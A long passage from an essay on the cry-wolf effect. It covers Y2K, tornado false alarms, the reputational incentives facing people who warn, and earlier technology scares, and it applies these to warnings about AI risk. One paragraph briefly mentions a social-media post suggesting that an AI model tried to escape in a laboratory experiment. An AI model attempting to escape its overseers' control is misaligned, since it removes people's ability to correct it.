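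Checks for the Y2K bug turned up real faults. Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would have failed to fire back at an attacker. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant, and the security system stopped anyone from getting in or out.

When the year 2000 arrived, the computer failures were mostly small. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film that its computer listed as a hundred years overdue. A much worse failure happened in Britain, where more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results because a hospital computer system had miscalculated their ages. The error was discovered only when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

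### A 5 percent warning that changed

Ross Anderson, a computer security expert at Cambridge, had given something very close to the boy's warning. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, recalls telling a university seminar in July 1998 that there was perhaps a 5 percent chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours. He put the chance of lesser but significant disruption at 15 percent, of disruption caused by business failures overseas at 60 percent, and of no measurable economic damage at 20 percent. He meant the 5 percent only as an order of magnitude, enough to justify a contingency plan. (He had already bought a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well, partly with the bug in mind.)

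The university then checked its systems. None of the faults it found would have seriously harmed its work, even if ignored until January 2000. Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted. He published this on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the outcome was known. Journalists who had covered his warnings heavily found the reassurance boring.

His 1998 estimate seems a fair reading of what engineers knew in 1998. By the end of 1999 he had looked, and the estimate was out of date. Estimates for embedded chips changed in the same way on a larger scale. Projections from late 1998 and early 1999 put their failure rate at 2 to 3 percent, while tests in the last months of 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem defended America's estimated $100 billion of spending on the grounds that the evidence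 available in 1998 and early 1999 had shown a real threat.

The economist John Quiggin, one of the few public sceptics before the event, disputes this. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that decisive evidence was available by the middle of 1999, when many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year. The consultancy Gartner expected about a third of all Y2K failures to occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio implied no such failures in 2000. Here the lack of reports was strong evidence, because the theory had predicted that failures would already be occurring. Yet in November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a semi-official British body, was still advising travellers to keep out of Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. That warning was too strong for the evidence then available.

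### The countries that spent little

A quiet January 2000 in a country that had repaired all its computers could not show whether the warnings about the millennium bug were accurate, because both those who believed the warnings and those who doubted them expected it. BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes the software engineer Anthony Finkelstein, who compared defenders of the repairs to a man selling tiger repellent on a London high street and pointing out that no customer had met a tiger. The better test is to look at what happened to people who made no repairs.

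Many of the countries and organizations that did little to prepare for Y2K were fine. Quiggin points out that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, that Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and that small firms and schools that had done nothing reopened in January 2000 with few difficulties. Anderson had noticed beforehand that large British companies were spending nine-figure sums while their counterparts in South Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, did nothing. As he put it, "they could not both be right!"

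The defenders have several answers, some of them good. Italy had done more than it seemed. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that when the country's Y2K coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had been working with them, and apparently nobody had told the government. Thomas cites figures that put Italy's spending in 1999 at $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Latecomers also paid less for repairs. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which worked under United Nations auspices, found that the price of repairing a line of business software fell from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents as automated tools improved. In Russia and Ukraine, engineers ran some power plants by hand.

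Quiggin accepts that very poor countries had few computers to fail, but calls that explanation absurd for Italy. He argues that countries with older machines should, if anything, have suffered more. He also asks why Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion if it could have waited and copied other people's repairs. The obvious reply is that somebody had to go first. Schools and small firms are harder for the defenders to explain, although some probably benefited from the software patches that went out worldwide, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues.

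### Why the dispute is hard to settle

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously and left most others until they failed, a policy he calls "fix on failure". Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat. Some were suppliers with equipment to sell, and a few of these refused to certify devices they knew had never contained a clock. Thomas regards some of the exaggeration as necessary to get anyone's attention.

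People still disagree about how much of the money went on things that didn't matter. Barton reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that the market research firm IDC put the cost of the hype at $70 billion, less than a quarter of the $320 billion it estimated the world had spent. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, suspected that 99 percent of the repair money was well spent. Quiggin thinks most of it was wasted.

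Nobody has the records needed to tell whether the Y2K repairs prevented serious harm or were largely unnecessary. Finkelstein complains that no one measured how often computer systems fail in ordinary times, so there is nothing to compare January 2000 with. Companies had no reason to publicise faults that they had fixed. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many there. Surveys before January 2000 showed that more than 70 percent of companies had already had Y2K glitches, and the public heard about almost none of them. Both sides of the dispute can use that figure, since it suggests that the fault was widespread and also that firms could fix it after it caused a failure. The Australian government's 17-page account of its programme did not compare costs and benefits.

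Officials also had little to gain from finding out whether the repairs were needed. Quiggin observes that anyone who advised waiting would have been blamed for a failure, while advising that everything be repaired was safe, because a quiet January would be credited to the repairs. In the comments under Quiggin's later essay, *Y2K*, a programmer described the headlines officials would face if nothing happened. They would be accused of wasting money if they had prepared, and called stupid but lucky if they hadn't. Quiggin, who was on the other side of the argument, agreed with him.

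A government could have answered much of the question with an experiment, by leaving computers unrepaired in a random sample of schools and small offices and comparing their failures in January 2000 with those in offices that had paid for repairs. But an official who proposed this would have had to explain to the chosen schools why nobody had helped them.

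## What unfulfilled warnings cost those who give them

When the harm someone warned about does not occur, their audience may believe later warnings less or respond to them less, which is called the cry-wolf effect. The person who gave the warning may also lose their reputation. The evidence for the cry-wolf effect is mixed, though people on both sides of the argument about AI tend to assume that it is strong.

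False alarms have had mixed effects in Carnation, a town of about 2,000 people below a dam in Washington State. In July 2020, a crew working on the dam's siren set it off by accident. A loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed, and residents sat in a traffic jam expecting a wall of water. The siren gave eight false alarms in four years, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. The mayor drove up to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. But the director of the town's senior centre said the alarms had left her staff better prepared.

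### Electric shocks and tornadoes

*Cry Wolf* (Breznitz, 1984) describes laboratory experiments in which Breznitz warned volunteers of a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. The volunteers could protect themselves at any point before the shock was due. Each cancelled shock lowered their trust in the warnings. But they had only the warnings to go on, whereas somebody at home during a storm can also look at the sky, turn on the television or ring a neighbour.

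American tornado warnings are a better test, because about three quarters of them are false alarms and the proportion varies from place to place. The economists Simmons and Sutter analysed tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, they killed and injured more people where the proportion of false alarms was higher. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between places, went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 percent more expected injuries. Some forecasters think they have seen this happen. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, a forecaster named Spann has no doubt that false alarms led to deaths in 2011. Almost 80 percent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false. However, Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and couldn't see whether people had taken shelter.

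Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings, asking within a month of each storm what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that proved false) were less likely to have done anything, and in particular less likely to have sheltered. If the researchers entered the ratio in percentage points, their coefficients imply that ten extra points cut the odds of acting at all by about 18 percent and the odds of sheltering, as opposed to doing nothing, by nearly 40 percent.

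The residents had little idea how often their warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from one to ten, 65 percent chose one or two, although in most of their areas more than half of the warnings had been false. Residents' behaviour was related to their county's actual false alarm ratio but not to their impressions of it. People might react to experiences they haven't counted, or the counties might differ in some way that the survey missed. Trainor and colleagues urged caution and asked for somebody to check the result.

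The next big survey, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not reproduce that finding. Among 4,162 residents of twelve southeastern states, it found no relation between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether people had taken protective action. Residents guessed on average that 39 percent of their warnings were false. The real average was about 87 percent, and the guesses did not correlate with the actual county ratios. People who thought false alarms were common were a little more likely to say they had acted.

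### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is probably statistical. Nearly every county in the southeast had a high ratio, so there was little variation in which to detect an effect. The average county had also received only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so its ratio was noisy, and about 30 percent of the respondents lived where every warning had been false. A null result from such data is weaker evidence than a sample of 4,162 would normally provide. The odd finding about people who think false alarms are common has a simple explanation too. People who go down to the basement every time are more likely to remember the times when no tornado came.

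Over 80 percent of the people Trainor and colleagues surveyed understood a false alarm as a predicted event that didn't happen, but some of them thought such a warning was justified anyway and others thought it was a mistake or even a lie. The reason for a false alarm seems to matter a good deal. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for agencies that issue warnings, Mackie (2023) advises that people who understand why a single false alarm happened will usually respond just as well to the next warning. Repeated false alarms are harder to excuse. Carnation had the worst combination, a siren that kept going off because it was broken.

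Hazards also differ in how much people must do to protect themselves, from going into a hallway for twenty minutes to evacuating a town. Sarah DeYoung, a disaster researcher, told Nautilus that false alarms had led to more vigilance in some communities and less in others. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports similarly mixed results for collision alarms. In some simulator studies, drivers comply less with an alarm that often goes off for nothing, while in others the false alarms make no difference.

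Failing to warn also damages credibility. In an online experiment by Katharina Hembach-Stunden and her colleagues, participants received forecasts for ten seasons and decided how many points to spend on protection against an extreme one. Those whose forecasts often gave false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, even when the forecast was favorable, because they no longer trusted reassuring forecasts. By the same logic, people should be somewhat less reassured by an AI company that has wrongly promised safety.

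### What a probability adds

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether people are more likely to keep heeding warnings after false alarms if the warnings include a probability. They had students play the manager of a road-maintenance company in a computer game, and analysed the choices of 354 of them. On each of 60 winter nights, a student saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000. Leaving the roads unsalted cost nothing on a mild night and $5,000 on a freezing one, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

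Most of the students also had a decision aid that told them when to salt. LeClerc and Joslyn changed how cautious the aid was, and some students saw the probability of freezing next to its advice. The students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

| Chance of freezing at which the aid advised salt | Share of its advice to salt that proved a false alarm | Trust, advice alone | Trust, advice with probability |
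|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 68% | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% or more | 64% | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% or more | 60% | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% or more | 53% | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The second row shows the best advice the aid could give, and its warnings were false alarms almost two times in three. An adviser who wanted a better record could have waited to warn until the chance reached 40 percent, but the students who followed that advice would have lost more money.

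Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, but this cry-wolf effect was small. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 percent made no statistically significant difference to their trust, compliance or decision quality. Adding the probability had a larger effect. Averaged over all four versions, it raised trust from 2.49 to 2.74, and students followed the advice more closely. With the 20 percent aid, students lost an expected $1,050 a night if they saw only the advice and $991 if they also saw the probability. Students with neither the aid nor the probability lost $1,084, and perfect play would have cost $920.

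One reason is that a mild night contradicts a forecast of freezing but not a forecast of a 30 percent chance of it. Students given only a single temperature also seem to have guessed that the forecast was uncertain, and may have thought better of a forecaster who admitted it. A probability also lets people apply their own threshold for salting, whereas advice to salt builds in someone else's. Similarly, according to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, compliance with volcano alerts falls fastest when people hear them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing.

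Explaining the reasoning did not substitute for giving the number. In an earlier version of the game, with 169 players, some had no aid and some got only the aid's advice. Others also read either the arithmetic behind the advice or a plain account of why salting is the better choice in the long run even when many nights turn out mild. Neither explanation improved players' trust or decisions, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to defend a false alarm by explaining expected loss.

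Giving a probability can make people less cautious about an unlikely disaster. In another version, where salting was worthwhile above about 17 percent, students who saw a probability between 17 and 23 percent salted less than students who saw only a temperature. They trusted the forecast, and a chance of one in five sounded low to them. Adding the advice to the probability removed this disadvantage. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" could easily have the same problem, since it's an enormous number for the end of humanity but a small one for most other purposes. A warning like his probably works best with both the number and a statement of what to do about it. The comparison is limited because the students found out every night whether they had been right.

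### What the warner expects

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people are reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. They expect that if nothing happens, others will see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. The reluctance appeared with natural, technological and financial risks, in American and Chinese samples, and among local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers, who are best placed to give some of these warnings.

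People were more reluctant to warn when they would be the only one doing so, and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence for it. Offering experts an anonymous way to warn helped.

The incentive is easy to write down. Society should act on a warning when the expected loss exceeds the cost of the precaution, but a warner who cares only about reputation speaks when

probability of the harm × credit for being right > probability of no harm × blame for being wrong

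For a warner who weighs only credit and blame, speaking up about a danger with a 5 percent probability is worthwhile if the credit for being right is more than 19 times the blame for being wrong. If credit and blame are equal, the warner keeps quiet about anything less likely than not, even though the danger might kill millions, as Caviola (2024) points out in *The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks*. For human extinction the expected credit is zero, because nobody would be around to give it. Real people also care about the harm itself, which is why some of them speak anyway.

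Tornado surveys suggest that warners may expect more blame than they would get. When Lim and colleagues asked how people felt after a warning turned out to be a false alarm, relief and gratitude had risen by well over a point on a five-point scale, while anger and contempt had hardly changed. Fifty-eight percent said that false alarms made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 38 percent said that false alarms made them second-guess warnings. Reactions to two volcanic crises were similar. Later opinion held that officials had been right to evacuate people from around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, in 1976, even though no eruption followed. The authorities who failed to warn people about Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia drew lasting criticism.

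But residents expect a weather service to warn them, and sheltering from a tornado is little trouble. Nobody is obliged to warn about superintelligence, and the precautions would cost a powerful industry a great deal of money. People attacked Coxon without waiting to see whether his warning would come true. Someone in his position has better reason to expect blame than a forecaster does, so the tornado surveys are only mildly reassuring.

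Besides blame, officials worry that the public will tire of warnings. *'Deaf Ears'*, a conference paper on emergency warnings, describes how agencies may play down a disaster or delay a warning for this reason. It also reports that disaster researchers regard this fatigue as largely a myth. If they are right, holding back warnings for fear of the cry-wolf effect may do more harm than the effect itself.

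Scientists have a further reason to keep quiet. The philosopher Huw Price argues, in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), that a researcher who warns about a new kind of catastrophe risks being seen as both a doomsayer and a holder of unorthodox views. His example is cold fusion, the claim from 1989 that nuclear fusion could occur near room temperature. Most physicists rejected the claim, and the subject became so disreputable that taking an interest in it could damage a career. Price worries that when researchers risk their reputations by considering an idea but not by dismissing it, a field will be slow to notice if the idea deserves a second look. Wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe would be much worse than wrongly dismissing cold fusion, which would mean missing a source of energy.

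### How silence changes what the public hears

Suppose an expert examining a new technology concludes that a warning is warranted 80 percent of the time if the technology is dangerous and 5 percent of the time if it is safe. If the expert always voices that conclusion, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 16. Silence has a probability of 20 percent if the technology is dangerous and 95 percent if it is safe, a ratio of about 0.21, so it divides the odds of danger by almost five.

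Now suppose fear for their reputation silences seven out of every eight people who would otherwise give a warning. The chance of a warning falls to 10 percent if the technology is dangerous and about 0.6 percent if it is safe. A warning is still 16 times as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. But silence is now about 0.9 times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe, so silence is almost no evidence either way. A public that doesn't know about the fear will go on treating silence as strong evidence of safety.

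That calculation assumes that everybody is equally afraid, but Caviola and colleagues found otherwise. If lone warners and people with speculative evidence hold back most, the public should tend to hear about new dangers late, once warners have company and hard evidence. The early warnings that do get through will come disproportionately from people who are unusually sure of themselves, don't mind being disliked, or have little reputation to lose. Moderate people who put the chance of harm at 3 percent are the most likely to stay silent. Listeners who judge the speakers fairly may then conclude that only cranks worry about the new danger.

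An anonymous channel would bring back some of the people who have stopped giving warnings, but listeners judge a warning partly by who gives it, and an unsigned one could come from anybody. A survey avoids most of this problem if it checks that its respondents are experts and publishes their answers without their names. However, the respondents risk nothing by answering, so their answers are less convincing than a resignation.

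### GPT-2

Critics who accuse the AI field of raising false alarms often start with GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues any text it is given) that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published a much smaller version but held back the full one, citing the danger that people would use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure it was right. Headlines simplified this to an AI "too dangerous to release". OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

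OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 in particular, but that doesn't make it alarmism. OpenAI had described fairly ordinary harms, not catastrophe, and its precaution was a nine-month delay while it looked for problems. Those harms did become common a few years later, when much better models made machine-written spam and impersonation cheap. The warning's weakness was that it gave no probability, so readers had to judge the danger by the precaution, and withholding a product looks dramatic.

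People remember the GPT-2 episode for a claim OpenAI did not make, and it still hurts the credibility of people who had nothing to do with the decision. When somebody today warns that a model could end civilization, a critic can answer that people said the same about GPT-2.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No laboratory paused. Companies have since trained and sold many systems more powerful than GPT-4, and civilization has not collapsed.

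The signatories wanted the six months for writing shared safety rules, and they gave no date for a disaster. But a reasonable reader could have inferred from the word "immediately" that the next model, or the one after, might be the dangerous one. People who inferred that have seen several such models arrive without catastrophe. They are right to adjust their views, but only modestly unless they took the letter to mean that disaster was likely.

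In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed again, as did his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability, date or policy.

The joint statement's brevity made it easy to sign. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent and someone who put it at 50 could both agree, and neither would be warning alone, which Caviola and colleagues' participants most wanted to avoid. Its brevity also means that no number of years without a disaster can show it to be false. But it left out a probability, which helped LeClerc and Joslyn's students keep their trust through a run of false alarms, so a joint statement like this protects its signers more than it protects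 the credibility of the next warning.

### A search for failed predictions

In December 2024 the technology columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". A writer who takes the risk of extinction seriously then looked for the failed predictions. The writer first checked several published accusations of crying wolf, and none cited a specific prediction of catastrophe that had since proved false. They mostly cited calls for regulation, such as the pause letter. One accused Hinton, who had said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that nobody can count as failed until 2043.

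The writer then asked for examples on Twitter. None of the replies contained a specific prediction that had since been refuted, though some were embarrassing. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, had classed models trained with at least 10^23 arithmetic operations as potentially posing an existential risk if seriously misaligned (pursuing goals at odds with people's). Meta had already released a model above that threshold. StopAI, a protest group, had reportedly claimed that every model above the same threshold risked causing extinction, demanded that companies delete them all, and later removed the claim from its website. The writer could not confirm this but did not find it surprising.

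The writer's main argument is that proposing a precaution differs from predicting a disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point with the example of a villager who sees no wolves, objects to posting a boy to watch the sheep in case one comes, and tells everyone to stop crying wolf. This argument answers many of the accusations. It works less well for The Future Society's threshold, because a very low threshold implies a claim about where the danger begins, and listeners can fairly hold that claim against whoever set it.

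This search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers leaned towards one side of the debate, so a critic with a good example had little reason to be reading. Deleted claims, such as those StopAI was said to have removed, would be hard to find. The standard was also high, excluding claims that were vague, had no date, or exaggerated the evidence without making a prediction. One reader complained that a popular account, AI Safety Memes, had reported a laboratory experiment in a way that implied an AI model had really tried to escape. Another reader defended the post as a fair summary, and a third thought it was misleading because it left out how the experiment was set up. The post would not have counted either way, although posts like it may well do more than any formal forecast to make people dismissive.

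The search supports a fairly narrow conclusion. The best-known warnings did not include dated predictions of catastrophe that have since failed, and critics who said otherwise had not produced an example. The writer also set a deadline, which is more useful to critics than anything most people who give these warnings have offered. If AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at the most, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that the movement cried wolf.

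Roose's other claim, that people are starting to discount the warnings, is easier to check. The public concern that Pew measures jumped in 2023, the year of the letter and the statement, and has stayed near that level since. If each uneventful release had made people believe the warnings less, that concern should have declined.

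## Earlier warnings about technology: which were overstated and which were right

Roose made his complaint while moderating a panel on AI, and one of the panellists, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo, gave a broader reason for not worrying. "Everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world", she said. Versions of this argument are so common that it helps to write it out:

1. People feared earlier technologies, and the fears proved false.
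2. Fears about AI resemble those earlier fears.
3. So fears about AI are probably false.

This is a reasonable approach. Insurers do much the same when they base a new driver's premium on the record of similar drivers. But they count the drivers who crashed as well as those who didn't, and they check that the new driver belongs in the group.

### Trains and electricity

The best-known evidence that people had absurd fears about trains is probably a legend. Around 1835, the Royal Bavarian medical college supposedly advised the state to prohibit steam railways because the speed would give passengers "delirium furiosum", a raving madness. The college supposedly also wanted a fence at least six feet high on both sides of the track, because even the sight of a passing locomotive could cause the madness. Joerges (1994), in *Expertise Lost*, recounts how generations of historians quoted this report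 from one another. One of them doubted it in 1920, later researchers searched the Bavarian archives without finding it, and the transport archive in Nuremberg finally decided that it had never existed. A railway anniversary volume traces the warning to a barber who raged against the trains. The story was useful for mocking experts, as Hitler did in *Mein Kampf*, and Gizmodo Australia has told it as fact.

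Victorian Britain had a scare about madness on trains, which the historian Milne-Smith, in *On the trail of madness*, classes among the "(micro) media panics". Some people thought the rocking and the speed drove men insane. IanVisits' *How steam trains drove Victorians to acts of madness* describes the newspaper stories and a practical reason for the fear. Carriages had separate compartments and no corridor, so a passenger shut in with a violent stranger could not get out before the next station. In August 1864 a sailor on a non-stop train to Peterborough accused his fellow passengers of robbing him and tried to climb out of the window. The others tried to pass a message along the train to the guard, but it never arrived. The suspected cause in the report was alcohol withdrawal, not the railway. The medical theory was wrong, but the danger of being trapped was real, and in 1868 Parliament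 required long-distance trains to give passengers a way to alert the crew.

Doctors also argued about "railway spine", the lasting complaints of crash survivors with no visible injury. According to Davidson's *Herbert William Page and the railway spine controversy*, the surgeon John Erichsen blamed inflammation of the spinal cord, and his influence, along with large court awards, made the public anxious about rail travel. In 1883 another surgeon, Herbert Page, argued that fright caused most of the symptoms. The symptoms he listed, including sleeplessness, being easily startled and poor concentration, resemble what doctors now call post-traumatic stress disorder. Page was a surgeon to two railway companies and testified for railways in court, so he had an obvious interest in doubting the warning, but he was closer to the truth about the cause. Erichsen eventually accepted much of Page's view.

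The fear of dying in a railway crash was sound. Thomas Morris' *Cured by a collision* notes that people died on Britain's railways in every year from 1840 to 1900, and that newspapers complained about it for decades before much improved. Some fears of electricity were also sound. In 1889 New Yorkers watched a lineman, John Feeks, die in the tangle of wires above a Manhattan street, and they demanded that the companies bury the wires. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, overstated the danger of his competitors' alternating current when he campaigned against it. But it's hard to find anyone credible who thought that trains or electricity would end the world.

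### Radio, comic books and social media

Fears about children's entertainment fit Guo's argument much better. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on film and radio. In a 1954 book based largely on his own young patients, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for juvenile delinquency. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in the New York Times, and legislators restricted comics, but adolescent aggression remained a problem. William Gaines, who published horror comics, had told the Senate that no comic book had ever ruined a normal child. He had a financial interest in saying so, but he was probably right. It took until 2012 for a researcher, Carol Tilley, to compare the book with Wertham's case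 notes and show that he had altered what children told him.

Orben, a psychologist, thinks panics about new technology recur in a four-stage cycle, which she calls Sisyphean after the figure in Greek myth who had to push the same boulder uphill forever. People first notice a new technology taking up children's time, assume that it affects all children alike, and link it to a trend that already worries them. Politicians then gain by standing up for children, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with the crudest question, whether the new one harms children in general, and only later ask which children, which content and how much. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and attention moves to it.

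Orben's account doesn't show that fears about technology are always false. If the public drops each worry because a newer one has come along, a fear's passing is little evidence of whether it was justified. Television's effect on violence was still in dispute when public concern shifted to video games. Orben also takes seriously the problem, described by the philosopher David Collingridge in 1980, that by the time a technology's harms are clear, so much depends on it that controlling it has become slow and expensive.

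Social media is the current case, and experts disagree about it. Orben and her colleague Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019 and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Future, an online magazine from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, repeats the comparison that made the finding famous, that eating potatoes has nearly the same effect. The psychologist Jean Twenge, however, blames smartphones and social media for the rise in teenage depression. A tiny average effect can hide serious harm to a minority. Comparing heavy and light users also can't detect a harm that affects both, as would happen if teenagers without accounts were lonelier because their friends had moved online. Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms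 since December 2025, without waiting for experts to agree. For now, social media neither supports nor weakens the argument from past panics.

### Two warnings about the end of the world

People have seriously asked at least twice whether a new technology might destroy the Earth in a single event. One was in 1942, when physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether it could ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn off the whole atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the possibility, and Hans Bethe calculated that such a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it. Teller and two colleagues later studied the problem in more detail and reached the same conclusion.

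In 2008 Walter Wagner, a Hawaii resident who had worked in nuclear medicine, sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, replied that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Because a black hole made by a cosmic ray could fly on into space, while one made by a collider might stay inside the Earth, physicists also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop such a black hole and have survived. The court dismissed the suit within months, and the collider has been smashing particles together since 2009.

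### Three warnings that were right

General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stops engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Doctors had long known that lead is a poison. In 1924 five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that made the additive, and the next year Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead would poison the public so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before anyone noticed. Thomas Midgley, who had discovered the additive, washed his hands in it in front of reporters. Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry paid for, was the leading authority for about forty years. He maintained that lead in the body was natural and that nobody had proved harm at ordinary levels. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern people carried about a hundred times the natural amount, and in 1979 the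 psychiatrist Herbert Needleman found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests.

Researchers with industry ties accused Needleman of misconduct, but official inquiries cleared him. He and David Gee later wrote the chapter on lead in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, 96 years after Henderson's warning.

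It took even longer for people to act on warnings about asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that the sharp, glass-like particles in asbestos dust were harming workers. In 1930 a government study of 363 asbestos workers found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. Britain then set rules for dust in factories, but the industry went on growing. In 1935 the president of one American manufacturer wrote to a lawyer at another that the less they said about asbestos the better. By 1960 studies had connected asbestos with two kinds of cancer, but Britain did not ban it until 1999.

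The warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, was more speculative and took much less time to settle. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy one molecule of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and then go on to destroy more. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, and the chairman of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, reportedly called the theory science fiction. He probably felt vindicated for a while, because by 1984 America's National Research Council had cut its estimate of the eventual loss to between 2 and 4 percent. The next year British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ice clouds in the polar stratosphere had sped up the destruction, an effect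 the 1974 theory did not include. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to restrict CFCs in 1987, 13 years after the warning.

In all three cases people who sold the product played down the danger. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), cite leaked documents showing that some companies recruited scientists, media experts and politicians to call on whenever somebody linked a product to a hazard, real or not. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. A newspaper reader can't easily tell these scientists' sincere caution from caution that a company has paid for.

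### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency published the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* in 2001. All of its cases were early warnings that people had failed to act on. The editors knew this was one-sided and asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner looked for these false alarms themselves. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books critical of precaution. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67 percent confidence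 that the activity did not pose it.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Destruction of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

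Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms in 88 cases, under 5 percent, and conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. That conclusion goes too far if the question is whether warnings tend to be accurate. The false claim that the measles vaccine causes autism did harm, but they don't count it as a false alarm because health agencies didn't act on it. Their test is also lopsided, since it treats cases with weak or conflicting evidence as unsettled, while many critics would call them scares. (A 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.) A few of their verdicts also look generous, such as listing the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk when food regulators consider it safe.

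Even if every case outside the first row was a false alarm, the 28 real risks would still be nearly a third of a list that came mostly from people trying to show that such fears are baseless. The list includes global warming, second-hand smoke and asbestos in schools. The ozone case comes from a 1994 book, published nine years after scientists reported the hole.

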